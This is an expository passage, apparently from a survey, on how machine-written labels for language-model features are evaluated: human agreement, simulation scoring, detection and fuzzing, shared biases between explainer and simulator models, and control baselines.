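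Researchers have often looked for features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, and taken them to represent reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

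For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, a language model looked for subtler counterexamples. It wrote text that sounded like reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". It also reworded passages of real reasoning until the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 features tested this way met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

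Like an expectation-following label, "reasoning" therefore produces both false alarms and misses when text contains reasoning without the usual phrases, or the phrases without reasoning. The study searched for these failures, with up to ten rounds per feature, so it shows that they occur but not how often each does. The label also came from how researchers had selected the features, not from an explainer. A full comparison would require building a set of inputs chosen without regard to whether the label fails on them.

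Its criteria were also strict. A feature that mixed some aspect of reasoning with a habit of speech would fail them, and Ma, Liang and colleagues do not rule out such features. "Reasoning" might be an incomplete label for a feature like that.

### Labels too vague to fail

The label "words in various contexts" fits every input, so it never misses, and its false alarm rate is 100% in both groups. The two-rate comparison would therefore class it as incomplete but faithful, although it describes nothing. An explainer could pass by giving only labels this vague. If a reader decides what fits a label only after seeing where the feature fired, a vague label may appear to have no errors.

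This can happen without any attempt to evade a test. EleutherAI found that when it asked explainers to reason step by step, they tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels. The prompt used to filter training examples for *SAEVerbalizer* tells a judge to be wary of labels such as "things", "terms" and "context words", and not to reward labels that describe only the topic of a whole sentence. The second instruction could catch the hospital label, but it could also penalize a correct label for a feature that does respond to a topic.

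How vague a label is also depends on the inputs used to test it. Among the 1,000 uses of "stop", the label "the word stop" is as uninformative as "words", because both fit every use. In a collection of 10 million tokens, "the word stop" rules out all but those 1,000. Researchers should therefore check that a label is informative on a broad sample of text before comparing its errors on close cases.

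McCann proposes a stricter requirement. The test pairs the labelled feature with a second feature that often fires on the same text, and uses passages on which only one of the two fires. A language model then uses the label to judge which passages belong to the labelled feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the model can only guess and is right about half the time. The evasive label "words in various contexts" would score low, but so would the faithful but incomplete label "plural nouns", so a low score does not distinguish between the two kinds of label.

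### Labels fitted only to the strongest activations

A label based only on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can miss much of what activates it. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, those passages were about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, but "buff" and Buffy, the television character, also activated the feature more weakly. The researchers had a language model use each label to predict which texts activated the feature. Its predictions were right 74% of the time with the label based on the strongest activations and 93% of the time with one based on the whole range.

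Using passages from the whole range of activations does not always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a clear label, and the model was right 89% of the time when using it. Passages from the whole range led to a muddled label about prepositions, articles and possession, and accuracy fell to 54%, little better than guessing.

Weak activity would matter less if it had little effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total influence came from the images that activated it most:

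| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's influence |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The 0.03% of images that activated a neuron most strongly had about nine times their proportional share of the influence, but they were too few to account for much of it. Weaker activations also came from different kinds of images. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals.

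These are neurons in an image network. Autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so their influence may not be spread so widely. But Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones in language-model features, so it is risky to assume that the weak ones can be ignored.

The snow neuron is a difficult case for the two-rate comparison. People who saw only its top images would expect it to respond to snow, and the label "snow and skiing" fails on the dogs, where that expectation is wrong. The label therefore seems to follow human expectation, though the explainer may have faithfully described everything it received.

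To check whether the explainer only lacked evidence, the researchers can keep the original division of the inputs, give the explainer images from the whole range and ask for a new label. If missing evidence was the only problem, the new label should mention dogs. If the label is still "snow and skiing", missing evidence does not explain the omission. A label that mentions dogs is less informative, because a person who saw the new images would mention them too. It shows that the explainer did not stick to the first guess, but the explainer might still be predicting what a better-informed person would write.

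### When words themselves follow human lines

A faithful explainer has to use human language, which has short names for the categories people care about but often none for the ones a model uses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* calls natural language an appealing medium, but one whose faithfulness is hard to evaluate. Even a simple feature can be awkward to name. Neuronpedia lists two machine-written labels for a GPT-2 feature (not the "don't stop" feature). One label is about the word "stop" and the other is about phrases related to stopping. English can easily name a word or a meaning, but if the feature responded to the word in some settings and the meaning in others, neither label would be quite right.

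Under a strict length limit, an incomplete but faithful label can look exactly like one that follows human expectation. Suppose an explainer has learned the full rule for the "don't stop" feature but must choose the label of at most three words with the best F1 score. "Stop after don't or won't" is too long. If the only candidates are the two labels in the first table, the explainer will choose "encouragement to persevere", and all of its errors will be in cases that people also get wrong. The comparison would give the same result for an explainer that had never learned the rule and only predicted what people would say.

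Allowing longer labels would help distinguish some incomplete but faithful labels from labels that follow human expectation. An explainer that has learned the rule can use the extra words to state it, while one that follows expectation is more likely to elaborate on the theme, perhaps with "encouragement to persevere in sport, work or illness". If the errors on inputs that people also get wrong mostly disappear as the length limit rises, the limit probably caused them. But each added detail may be false, and some features cannot be described adequately in a phrase of any reasonable length.

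For those features, the researchers can ask the explainer whether the feature would fire on "the bleeding won't stop" or "never stop trying". It should answer from the evidence it was given, not from its label. If it gets such cases right but still writes "encouragement to persevere", it had picked up at least part of the rule but did not express it in the label.

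## Why agreement with human judgment cannot detect the problem

The two-rate comparison works only if researchers know where people's expectations are wrong. Most evaluations that involve people do not check this. They measure how often people approve of a label, or how often it matches one a person would write. A high rate shows that the labels convince people, but not that they are accurate.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

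*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The paper discusses explanations of single decisions, but the distinction also applies to feature labels, where faithfulness is how accurately the label describes what the feature computes. "Hospital admissions and patient records" is a plausible but unfaithful label for the hospital feature.

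One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations people wrote and then explains another model's decisions. Its training rewards it for sounding like those people, whether or not its explanations match how the other model decided. They also imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

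An explanation can also be useful without describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility as a third property, separate from the other two.

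Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of explanations should play no part in evaluating their faithfulness. People who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out human-written reference answers, because these reflect what people think the model should do.

This claim is a little too strong for features, since a researcher who has tested a feature by experiment can judge its labels quite well. But that judgment is reliable because of the experiment, and a rater who has only read the top-activating passages has no comparable evidence.

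### How people's judgments enter a score

The most direct method is to ask people to rate labels. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text up to a full description of the active tokens. They then compared how each automated score ranked the labels with the human ratings, and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.69. This is a reasonable check for gross failures, but an automated score that caught mistakes people miss would correlate less well with the human ratings, so the check would rank it lower.

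Another method compares the explainer's label with a reference label. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* describes a version in which an OpenAI model turns both labels into vectors, and the score is how closely the vectors point in the same direction. If a person wrote the reference, the score measures how well the explainer predicts what that person would write.

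Good references are also slow to collect. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image features, 21 participants named what two features responded to, working from five top images for each. The task took them 25 minutes on average. They saw how strongly each part of an image activated the feature, but only for top images, and that kind of evidence makes the hospital feature look like a topic.

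A language model can also do the judging. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) gave two models the same instructions and materials as its human judges and collected 38 responses from each model, to match the number of participants. If a judge model agrees with people on a sample, researchers can use it to rate far more labels than people could. But the more closely the model matches people's judgments, the more of their shared mistakes it repeats. Some judge models never see the feature's activity. The one in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, for example, compares a new label with an existing Neuronpedia label.

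### A calculation with 1,000 features

Suppose people label 900 of 1,000 features correctly and 100 incorrectly. A faithful explainer that labels all 1,000 correctly agrees with them on 900. An explainer that gives the labels people expect agrees with them on all 1,000, including the 100 they get wrong, so a developer who picks the explainer with the higher agreement score picks the less accurate one.

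Now suppose researchers find and correct 50 of the human errors. The faithful explainer's score rises to 950. An explainer that still follows the old expectations also scores 950, because it agrees with the judges on the 900 features they always had right and the 50 they still have wrong. A third explainer, which follows the corrected judges, scores 1,000.

| Explainer | Correct labels | Agreement with original judges | Agreement with corrected judges |
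|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1,000 | 900 | 950 |
| Follows the original judges | 900 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Follows the corrected judges | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |

To see why this happens, let *r* be the number of features on which the explainer and the judges are both right, *m* the number on which the explainer repeats a mistake the judges made, and *c* the number on which the explainer is right and the judges are wrong. Then

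$$\text{agreement} = r + m, \qquad \text{correct labels} = r + c$$

Agreement counts a repeated mistake the same as a shared correct answer, and it doesn't count correct labels where the judges are wrong. With 100 human errors, a score of 900 could mean anywhere from 800 to 1,000 correct labels. A perfect score narrows this to exactly 900, because the explainer must have repeated all 100 errors. After the correction, a score of 950 could mean anywhere from 900 to 1,000 correct labels, and one of the two tied explainers has 900 while the other has 1,000.

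Better judges narrow the faithful explainer's deficit against the one that copies the current judges, from 100 points before the correction to 50 after it. But the copier still scores higher until no errors are left, and a developer who doesn't know how many are left can't tell which explainer is faithful.

Correcting the judges distinguishes the two explainers, because the faithful one gains 50 points and the one that follows the old expectations loses 50. But all the information comes from the 50 features whose function researchers established in some other way. On those features alone, the faithful explainer would score 50 and the other 0. An explainer that had learned to follow the corrected judges would also get all 50 right, while still repeating the judges' other mistakes.

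The numbers are idealized. A real faithful explainer makes mistakes, most of which would lower its score further. Real labels also often agree only partly.

### When people look more closely

Annotators read the activating passages and can often recognize a correct label that they would not have thought of. A rater who sees "field names on a form" beside the hospital passages may notice that every mark falls on a colon and prefer that label to the hospital one. Rating labels is therefore a better test than matching a reference label, because the only errors that matter are those where judges would still reject the correct label after reading it.

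Careful annotation helps when the passages contain the evidence. In the BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues did not tell annotators whether a set of sentences strongly activated a neuron or was drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But careful annotation of one collection of text could not have revealed that a neuron's pattern changed in another.

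Expectations can also distort a comparison between explanation methods. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested this with models that answer questions about a short passage. Participants read the question and passage, saw the ten words that an explanation method rated most important, and tried to predict the model's answer. After each attempt, they saw the model's actual answer.

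One model was accurate, so its answers were usually the ones a sensible reader would give. Another had learned the rule of finding the last word of the question and picking the first place it appears in the passage. Without explanations, participants predicted this model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. They did not work out the rule even after repeated feedback.

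The two explanation methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, both estimate how much each word affected the output. Which one looked better depended on the model:

| Model | Correct predictions with plain gradients | Correct predictions with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the silly rule | 69% | 58% |

A second experiment asked people to choose the better of two models from the highlighted words. When the choice was between the accurate model and the silly one, people chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the alternative was a mediocre model whose answers were less obviously strange, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance. In half of their comments on integrated gradients in that condition,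 people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

The experiment does not show which method is right, since González and colleagues leave open that integrated gradients may have been more faithful and that experts might have made better use of them. It used highlighted words, not feature labels, and it scored people against the model's real answers, which is stricter than asking whether they like an explanation. Even so, the ranking of the methods reversed once people could no longer rely on what they would have answered themselves.

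### Averaging several annotators

Adding annotators removes mistakes that differ from person to person. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that online workers were wrong about 13% of the time when deciding whether an image contained a simple concept, such as a lizard. If each worker errs independently at that rate, a majority vote of three workers is wrong 4.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 0.3% of the time.

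The same study combined ratings with Bayes' rule, which reached a given accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings as simpler methods. The calculation assumes that each worker errs at random. Suppose three raters all approve of the hospital label, and that before hearing from them the label seemed as likely to be right as wrong. The probability that it is right then comes out as

$$\frac{0.87^3}{0.87^3 + 0.13^3} \approx 0.997$$

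If all three raters approved because the same admission forms misled them, their approvals amount to one piece of evidence, not three, and the 99.7% figure is unfounded. Using a thousand raters would push the figure closer to 100% without correcting this error.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics can correct for careless workers but cannot make up for knowledge the workers lack, so a crowdsourced evaluation may favor simple descriptions over accurate ones that take expertise to recognize. Their study reduces this risk by having workers mark which images contain the concept named in the label, instead of asking them whether the label is good. Software then compares their marks with the neuron's real activations.

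Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already warned that some biases may be common to all users. When people have a faulty picture of a model, human evaluation can reward an explanation for resembling that picture. Herman expects the effect to grow over time, because researchers publish and imitate the methods that score best. One proposed remedy is to measure what users expect and put it into the training objective as a separate term:

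$$C \sum_i \left(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here *y*<sub>user</sub> is what the user expects on input *xᵢ*, *ŷ*<sub>expl</sub> is what the explanation predicts, and *C*, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. The term penalizes an explanation for departing from what the user expects, so an explainer trained on this term alone would learn only to match users' expectations. Writing the term down at least lets developers see this influence and limit it, but they would first have to measure users' expectations, and Herman admits that any they fail to measure would continue to influence explanations undetected.

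### Showing the judge counterexamples

A judge who saw the boat form, with its colons marked, would reject the label "hospital admissions and patient records". Showing judges such counterexamples is the best reply to the calculation, and it works in practice. OpenAI found that its labels scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised the labels based on the neurons' actual responses.

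But the boat form is informative because someone ran it through the target model and recorded how the feature responded. Anyone can then compare that response with the label, and the judge's general opinion of the label adds little. If the judge only imagined how the feature would respond, the imagined response would probably follow the same expectation that produced the hospital label.

Some evaluations with human participants already work this way. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a feature's label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature, and choose the one they think does. With labels from the study's new method, annotators chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. The annotators apply the label rather than rate it, and their answers are scored against the feature's real activity.

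How well such a test works depends on its pairs of texts. If both texts come from a collection whose only forms are hospital forms, the hospital label may do well unless the inactive text is also about a hospital.

### Human evaluation without labels

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call human evaluation the "gold standard" for interpretability and accept language models as evaluators only to the extent that they agree closely with people. But their test has no labels for people to approve. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if the person cannot say how the texts differ.

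The evaluator sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and their active tokens are marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has about as many marks, placed at random. The evaluator must identify the intruder, so random guessing is correct 20% of the time. The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak and strong activity can be tested separately.

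Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, on 105 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the other texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. On a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five questions each, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. That last correlation is weak evidence of how well strangers would agree, because it comes from only two people, who designed the test together.

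Dropping the label keeps its wording from lowering a clear feature's score or raising a muddled one's. Real activations also determine the right answer, so an evaluator with the wrong idea about a feature loses points whenever that idea leads to choosing the wrong text. Human judgment is the standard only for whether people can see a pattern, which is a fair use of it.

An evaluator can still find the intruder for the wrong reason. For the hospital feature, the four activating texts would all be admission forms, and the intruder would almost certainly be about something else. An evaluator who thought the feature was about hospitals would do as well as one who had noticed the colons. Evaluators can therefore score highly on the texts in the test without knowing the rule the feature follows.

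It is hard to say how much evaluators depend on this kind of shortcut, but they probably use both the subject of the texts and the marks on active tokens. In the same study, a small model that only measures how similar texts are to each other gave scores that correlated at 0.78 with the human ones after special training, which might suggest that people mostly look for the text on a different subject. Without that training the correlation was 0.42, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the untrained version could not use the marks.

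A variant of the test checks whether a feature's obvious theme holds at different activation strengths. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had one meaning and was either on or off, nobody could find the odd text more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth and the other four came from the strongest. This is further evidence that many features' weak activity looks different from their strong activity. With one strong text among four weak ones, the model succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the variant does not reliably detect such differences.

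Paulo and Belrose also found that people mostly scored higher than Claude on the same features. They welcome this as a sign that language models are not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. This is reassuring for anyone who wants features that people can understand, but it is less welcome for detecting expectation-following explainers, which would miss rules that are real but convoluted. A judge model that spotted such a rule would answer more questions correctly than people do, but its scores would correlate less well with theirs, so it would be a worse judge by the gold standard.

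The test also assesses features, not explainers, so a feature on which people find every intruder can still carry a wrong label.

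## Scoring labels by predicted activations, and the assumptions explainer and simulator share

Testing an explainer requires using its labels. OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL did this with *simulation scoring*, in which a simulator model predicts a feature's activations from its label and the predictions are compared with the real activations. Nobody has to approve the label, and a label that everyone likes still scores badly if it leads to wrong predictions.

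### From a label to a number

The simulator model receives the label and a new text, but not the activations. For every token, it assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If 8 and 10 each get a probability of one half, the prediction is 9.

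The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *s*, taken over all tokens *t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the predictions tend to be high where the real activations are low. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score.

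Take six tokens from an admission form, "Ward:" on one line and "Blood type:" on the next, and the feature that fires on the colon after a field name. The numbers are invented:

| | Ward | : | line break | Blood | type | : | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "colons after field names on a form" | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.99 |
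| Predicted from "hospital admissions and patient records" | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −0.57 |

For the correct label, the numerator is 102 and the denominator is √110 × √97.3, or about 103.5, so the score is 0.99. With the hospital label, the simulator model predicts activity on the medical words, where there is none, so the label's score is negative.

In practice, scores pool tokens from many excerpts. Choi and colleagues took the 20 excerpts on which a neuron was most active from a set the explainer had not seen, and added five random ones. The random excerpts penalize broad labels, because such labels can lead the simulator to predict activity on unrelated text.

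Most of OpenAI's labels did poorly on this test. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI says most of those neurons were not very interesting. Even a label that scores 0.8 accounts for only 64% (0.8 squared) of the variation in a feature's activity on the texts used.

Changing the features can also raise scores. Atkinson and Feucht describe a procedure in which OpenAI labelled random directions in one layer, then adjusted each direction so that its activity fitted the predictions better. After repeated rounds, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This is a sensible way to look for directions that are easy to describe, but it means a high average may be due as much to the choice of features as to the explainer.

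### What real activations can catch

Choi and colleagues, who worked at the research organization Transluce, had an explainer write several candidate labels for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the highest simulation score. The top passages for one neuron in the last layer include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, a Russian answer about data sets and an Italian text on dark matter. Its five candidates, in shortened form, scored as follows:

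| Candidate label | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Delimited technical terms | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

Someone who skimmed those passages might well have settled for the label "technical or official documents." The neuron responds to a piece of spelling, which makes it a good example of a counterintuitive feature. Scoring identified the right kind of label without any human judgment, while a human reviewer might or might not have approved it. But scoring can only rank the candidates it is given, so it would not have helped if all five of the explainer's labels had been about documents.

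### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues also object that it concentrates on text where the feature is active. Such text makes up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an autoencoder's feature, so they consider it more important for a label to distinguish active text from inactive text. They proposed several scores that need less compute, two of which are now widely used.

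In *detection*, the simulator model reads the label and a short text and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, it reads a text with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature fires on the marked tokens. A fuzzing test of the hospital feature might mark the colon in one copy of "Ward:" and the word "Ward" in another, and only the colon would be correct. For each feature, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used 50 texts that activated it, five from each tenth of its activity range, and 50 that did not.

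Detection is more forgiving because the simulator doesn't have to find the exact token. The label "field names on a form" would do well on detection but might do worse on fuzzing, since a literal reader would expect marks on the names and not on the colons. The opposite gap can also be informative, because Paulo and colleagues point out that a label which identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

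*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses such scores. GPT-4o-mini described the top-activating passages of 100 neurons, then used each description to classify 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for a model designed to be sparse and 57% for a small dense one, where guessing would give 50%. The study cites the score's close match with human assessments as a reason to trust it, but a better reason is that the correct answers come from the neurons' recorded activations.

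### Ordinary text rarely contains the deciding case

Real activations can show that a label is wrong only on texts where the label doesn't match the feature's behavior. EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring favors recall, so predictions from the label "stop" can correlate highly with the activations of a "don't stop" feature.

The label's score depends on the texts used to test it. Suppose, as before, that the feature fires on 100 of the 1,000 uses of "stop" in a collection of 10 million tokens, always with the same strength, and that the simulator predicts activity on all 1,000. Over the whole collection, the correlation would be about √(100/1,000), or 0.32. A real test uses the top excerpts, each of which contains a "stop" that activates the feature, and a few random ones. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 3% chance of containing the word. If every "stop" in the excerpts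 activates the feature, the predictions are perfect and the same label scores 1.

Detection has a similar weakness. Every active text for the hospital feature is an admission form. Suppose one ordinary text in 100 is prose about hospitals. Then 50 silent texts would include 0.5 such texts on average, and the hospital label should lead to about 99.5 correct answers out of 100. The correct label would lead to 100, a difference too small to notice. If researchers instead chose 25 of the silent texts from hospital prose, the hospital label's score would fall to 75%. Adding a boat form to the active texts would lower it further.

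In that calculation, the simulator model interprets the label correctly, and the wrong label passes because of the choice of texts. The next weakness is in the simulator itself.

### When the simulator model fills in the label

A label produces no predictions by itself. The simulator model has to work out what the label implies for each token, and it may supply something that the label leaves out. Suppose a different simulator model has learned to associate patient records with printed forms, and therefore expects activity where a form's fields end. Given the same hospital label, it might predict this:

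| | Ward | : | line break | Blood | type | : | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "hospital admissions and patient records" | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.96 |

The label's score rose from −0.57 to 0.96, although the label, the text and the feature stayed the same. The explainer saw forms and wrote "patient records", and the simulator read "patient records" and predicted activations on forms. Their errors cancelled because both associated forms with patient records.

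Models that learned from similar text are likely to share many such associations, and the explainer and simulator are often the same model. Oikarinen and Weng note that OpenAI used GPT-4 both to write labels and to predict activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* used Llama 3.1 70B for both tasks. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also uses one model for both.

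Any reader of a label has to infer some details it leaves out. Given "field names on a form", the reader has to guess that the feature activates on the colon, and a simulator model that shares the explainer's habits of description will guess better. Shared habits can therefore also help a correct but loosely worded label score well. They become a problem when the label omits the feature's actual rule, because the score then reflects information that a different reader would not find in the label.

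Choi and colleagues' results are consistent with such an effect. Their machine-written labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human-written labels, whereas OpenAI had found GPT-4's labels worse than people's. Better methods may explain the reversal, since they chose the best of 25 candidate labels for each neuron. But they had also trained their simulator on labels from their own explainer, so it may have been better at predicting activations from that explainer's phrasing. Choosing the best of 25 also favors labels from which the simulator predicts activations better than the wording justifies.

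Atkinson and Feucht discuss a more extreme version of the worry, which they call steganography, where a label might predict activations well through a code that people can't interpret. OpenAI checked for this by testing whether people preferred higher-scoring labels, and they did. This result is reassuring about secret codes, because a label meaningful only to GPT-4 would probably look odd to a person. But it does much less to rule out problems like the hospital label, which looks natural and which people would probably prefer.

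### Training the simulator model on people's predictions

One possible remedy is to train the simulator model to interpret labels as people do. Researchers would give people labels and new texts, ask them to predict the feature's activation on each token, and train the simulator on those predictions. The score would still measure accuracy rather than human approval, because the simulator's predictions would be compared with the feature's real activations.

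Training the simulator on human predictions could help in the six-token example. Most people who read "hospital admissions and patient records" would probably expect activity on "Ward" and "Blood", not on colons. A simulator trained on their predictions would do the same, and the label's score would fall from 0.96 to about −0.57. Atkinson and Feucht also report that in OpenAI's study, which used 2023 models, larger simulators were more accurate but had not reached human performance.

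The remedy would change little in detection. People given the hospital label would predict, as an untrained simulator model would, that an admission form activates the feature, and they would be right about every form in the collection.

Much also depends on what people do when a label doesn't settle the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studied models' explanations of their own answers, told annotators to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use human knowledge for anything it left out. It then judged automated predictors by their agreement with the annotators. This is reasonable for finding out what an explanation conveys in normal use, but a simulator trained on such answers would learn to fill gaps with common knowledge. If that knowledge happened to link a wrong label to the right tokens, the training would strengthen the assumption that explainer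 and simulator share.

For this purpose, it would be better to ask people to predict activity only where the label itself calls for it, and to let them answer "can't tell". Researchers could then count how often a label gave no guidance.

Human errors would also enter the training data, especially where a label is hard to apply. For example, the label about "ab" fragments covers the Cyrillic letters "НАБ", which many English readers would miss. A simulator model that copied these readers would give this accurate label a lower score because people find it hard to apply. Scores would drop most for counterintuitive features, where an accurate label is most valuable.

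### Predictions that hardly depend on the explanation

A simulator model's success can also be a misleading measure of an explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) identified two ways this can happen. The simulator model may guess the answer from the input alone, or the explanation may reveal the answer.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found both problems in a test of explanations for text classifiers, which, for example, sort biographies by profession or film reviews as positive or negative. The simulator model had to predict the classifier's choice of class for a new text, including when that choice would be wrong.

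Each run used 40 texts. In most versions of the test, the simulator model saw 20 of them with the classifier's answers and, in some versions, an explanation. It then predicted the classifier's answers on the other 20. The classifier had classified half of the texts correctly, so a simulator model that always gave the correct class would match it only half the time and score 0.5. The researchers repeated this with 50 random selections of texts for each dataset or group of classes.

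In the barest version, the simulator model received the task description and the names of the classes, with no examples and no explanation. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it matched the classifier on every text the classifier got right, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The simulator model had no information about this classifier, yet it reproduced many of the classifier's mistakes. This is direct evidence that separately trained models can err in the same way. Some of these shared errors may be sensible answers to ambiguous texts, or cases where the dataset's answer is doubtful, but they would still inflate an explanation's score.

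Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In one comparison, where the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described a concept that counted against "dentist" with the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty". Another described a concept that counted in favor of it with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Both methods averaged 0.712 across the three kinds of prompt that used concepts, so very different explanations could leave the score unchanged. The tie doesn't show that a false explanation did as well as a true one, because both descriptions may be true of the classifier.

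The explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, and the simulator model could rely less on its own answer. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier's choices even where its own answer differed didn't help, and generally lowered its scores. On the IMDB film-review dataset, it gave the correct class nearly every time, whichever prompt it received.

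Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0" prevents a simulator model from solving the task directly. Poché and colleagues therefore tried an explanation that only revealed what the anonymous labels stood for, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method under anonymous labels. Removing the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym could reveal the same information.

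These experiments concern a classifier's outputs rather than the activity of its features. Guessing without a label should be harder for features, because a simulator model can work out who is a surgeon without help but has no obvious way to infer that an unlabelled feature fires on colons. Giving the answer away should also be harder, because the explainer writes the label before anyone chooses the test texts, though a collection full of copies of one form would weaken that protection. Poché and colleagues also used simulator models of at most 15 billion parameters, with no step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones might make more use of explanations.

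### Missing and shuffled labels

The simplest control is to repeat the test without a label. If a simulator model scores 0.60 with the label and 0.45 without it, the label adds only 0.15. This control seems especially worthwhile for fuzzing, because correct marks may fall in more sensible places than incorrect ones, and a simulator model might detect that difference without any information about the feature.

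Paulo and colleagues built a baseline of this kind into another of their methods, the *surprisal* score. They measure how much more probable a text *x* becomes to a language model when the label *z* comes before it, compared with a fixed stand-in label *z̃*:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

A good label should raise the probability of texts that activate the feature more than that of texts that don't. In their tests, this score agreed least with the other scores, and they thought the method needed improvement.

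Another control is to shuffle the labels, so that the simulator model predicts each feature's activity from the label of a different feature. If the average score hardly changes, it did not come from the content of the labels. Shuffling across all features makes the test too easy to pass, since almost any label about hospitals will score higher than one about football on hospital forms. Exchanging labels only among features that fire on similar text is a stricter test. If "hospital admissions and patient records" also predicts the activity of a feature for drug names, the label describes both features only loosely.

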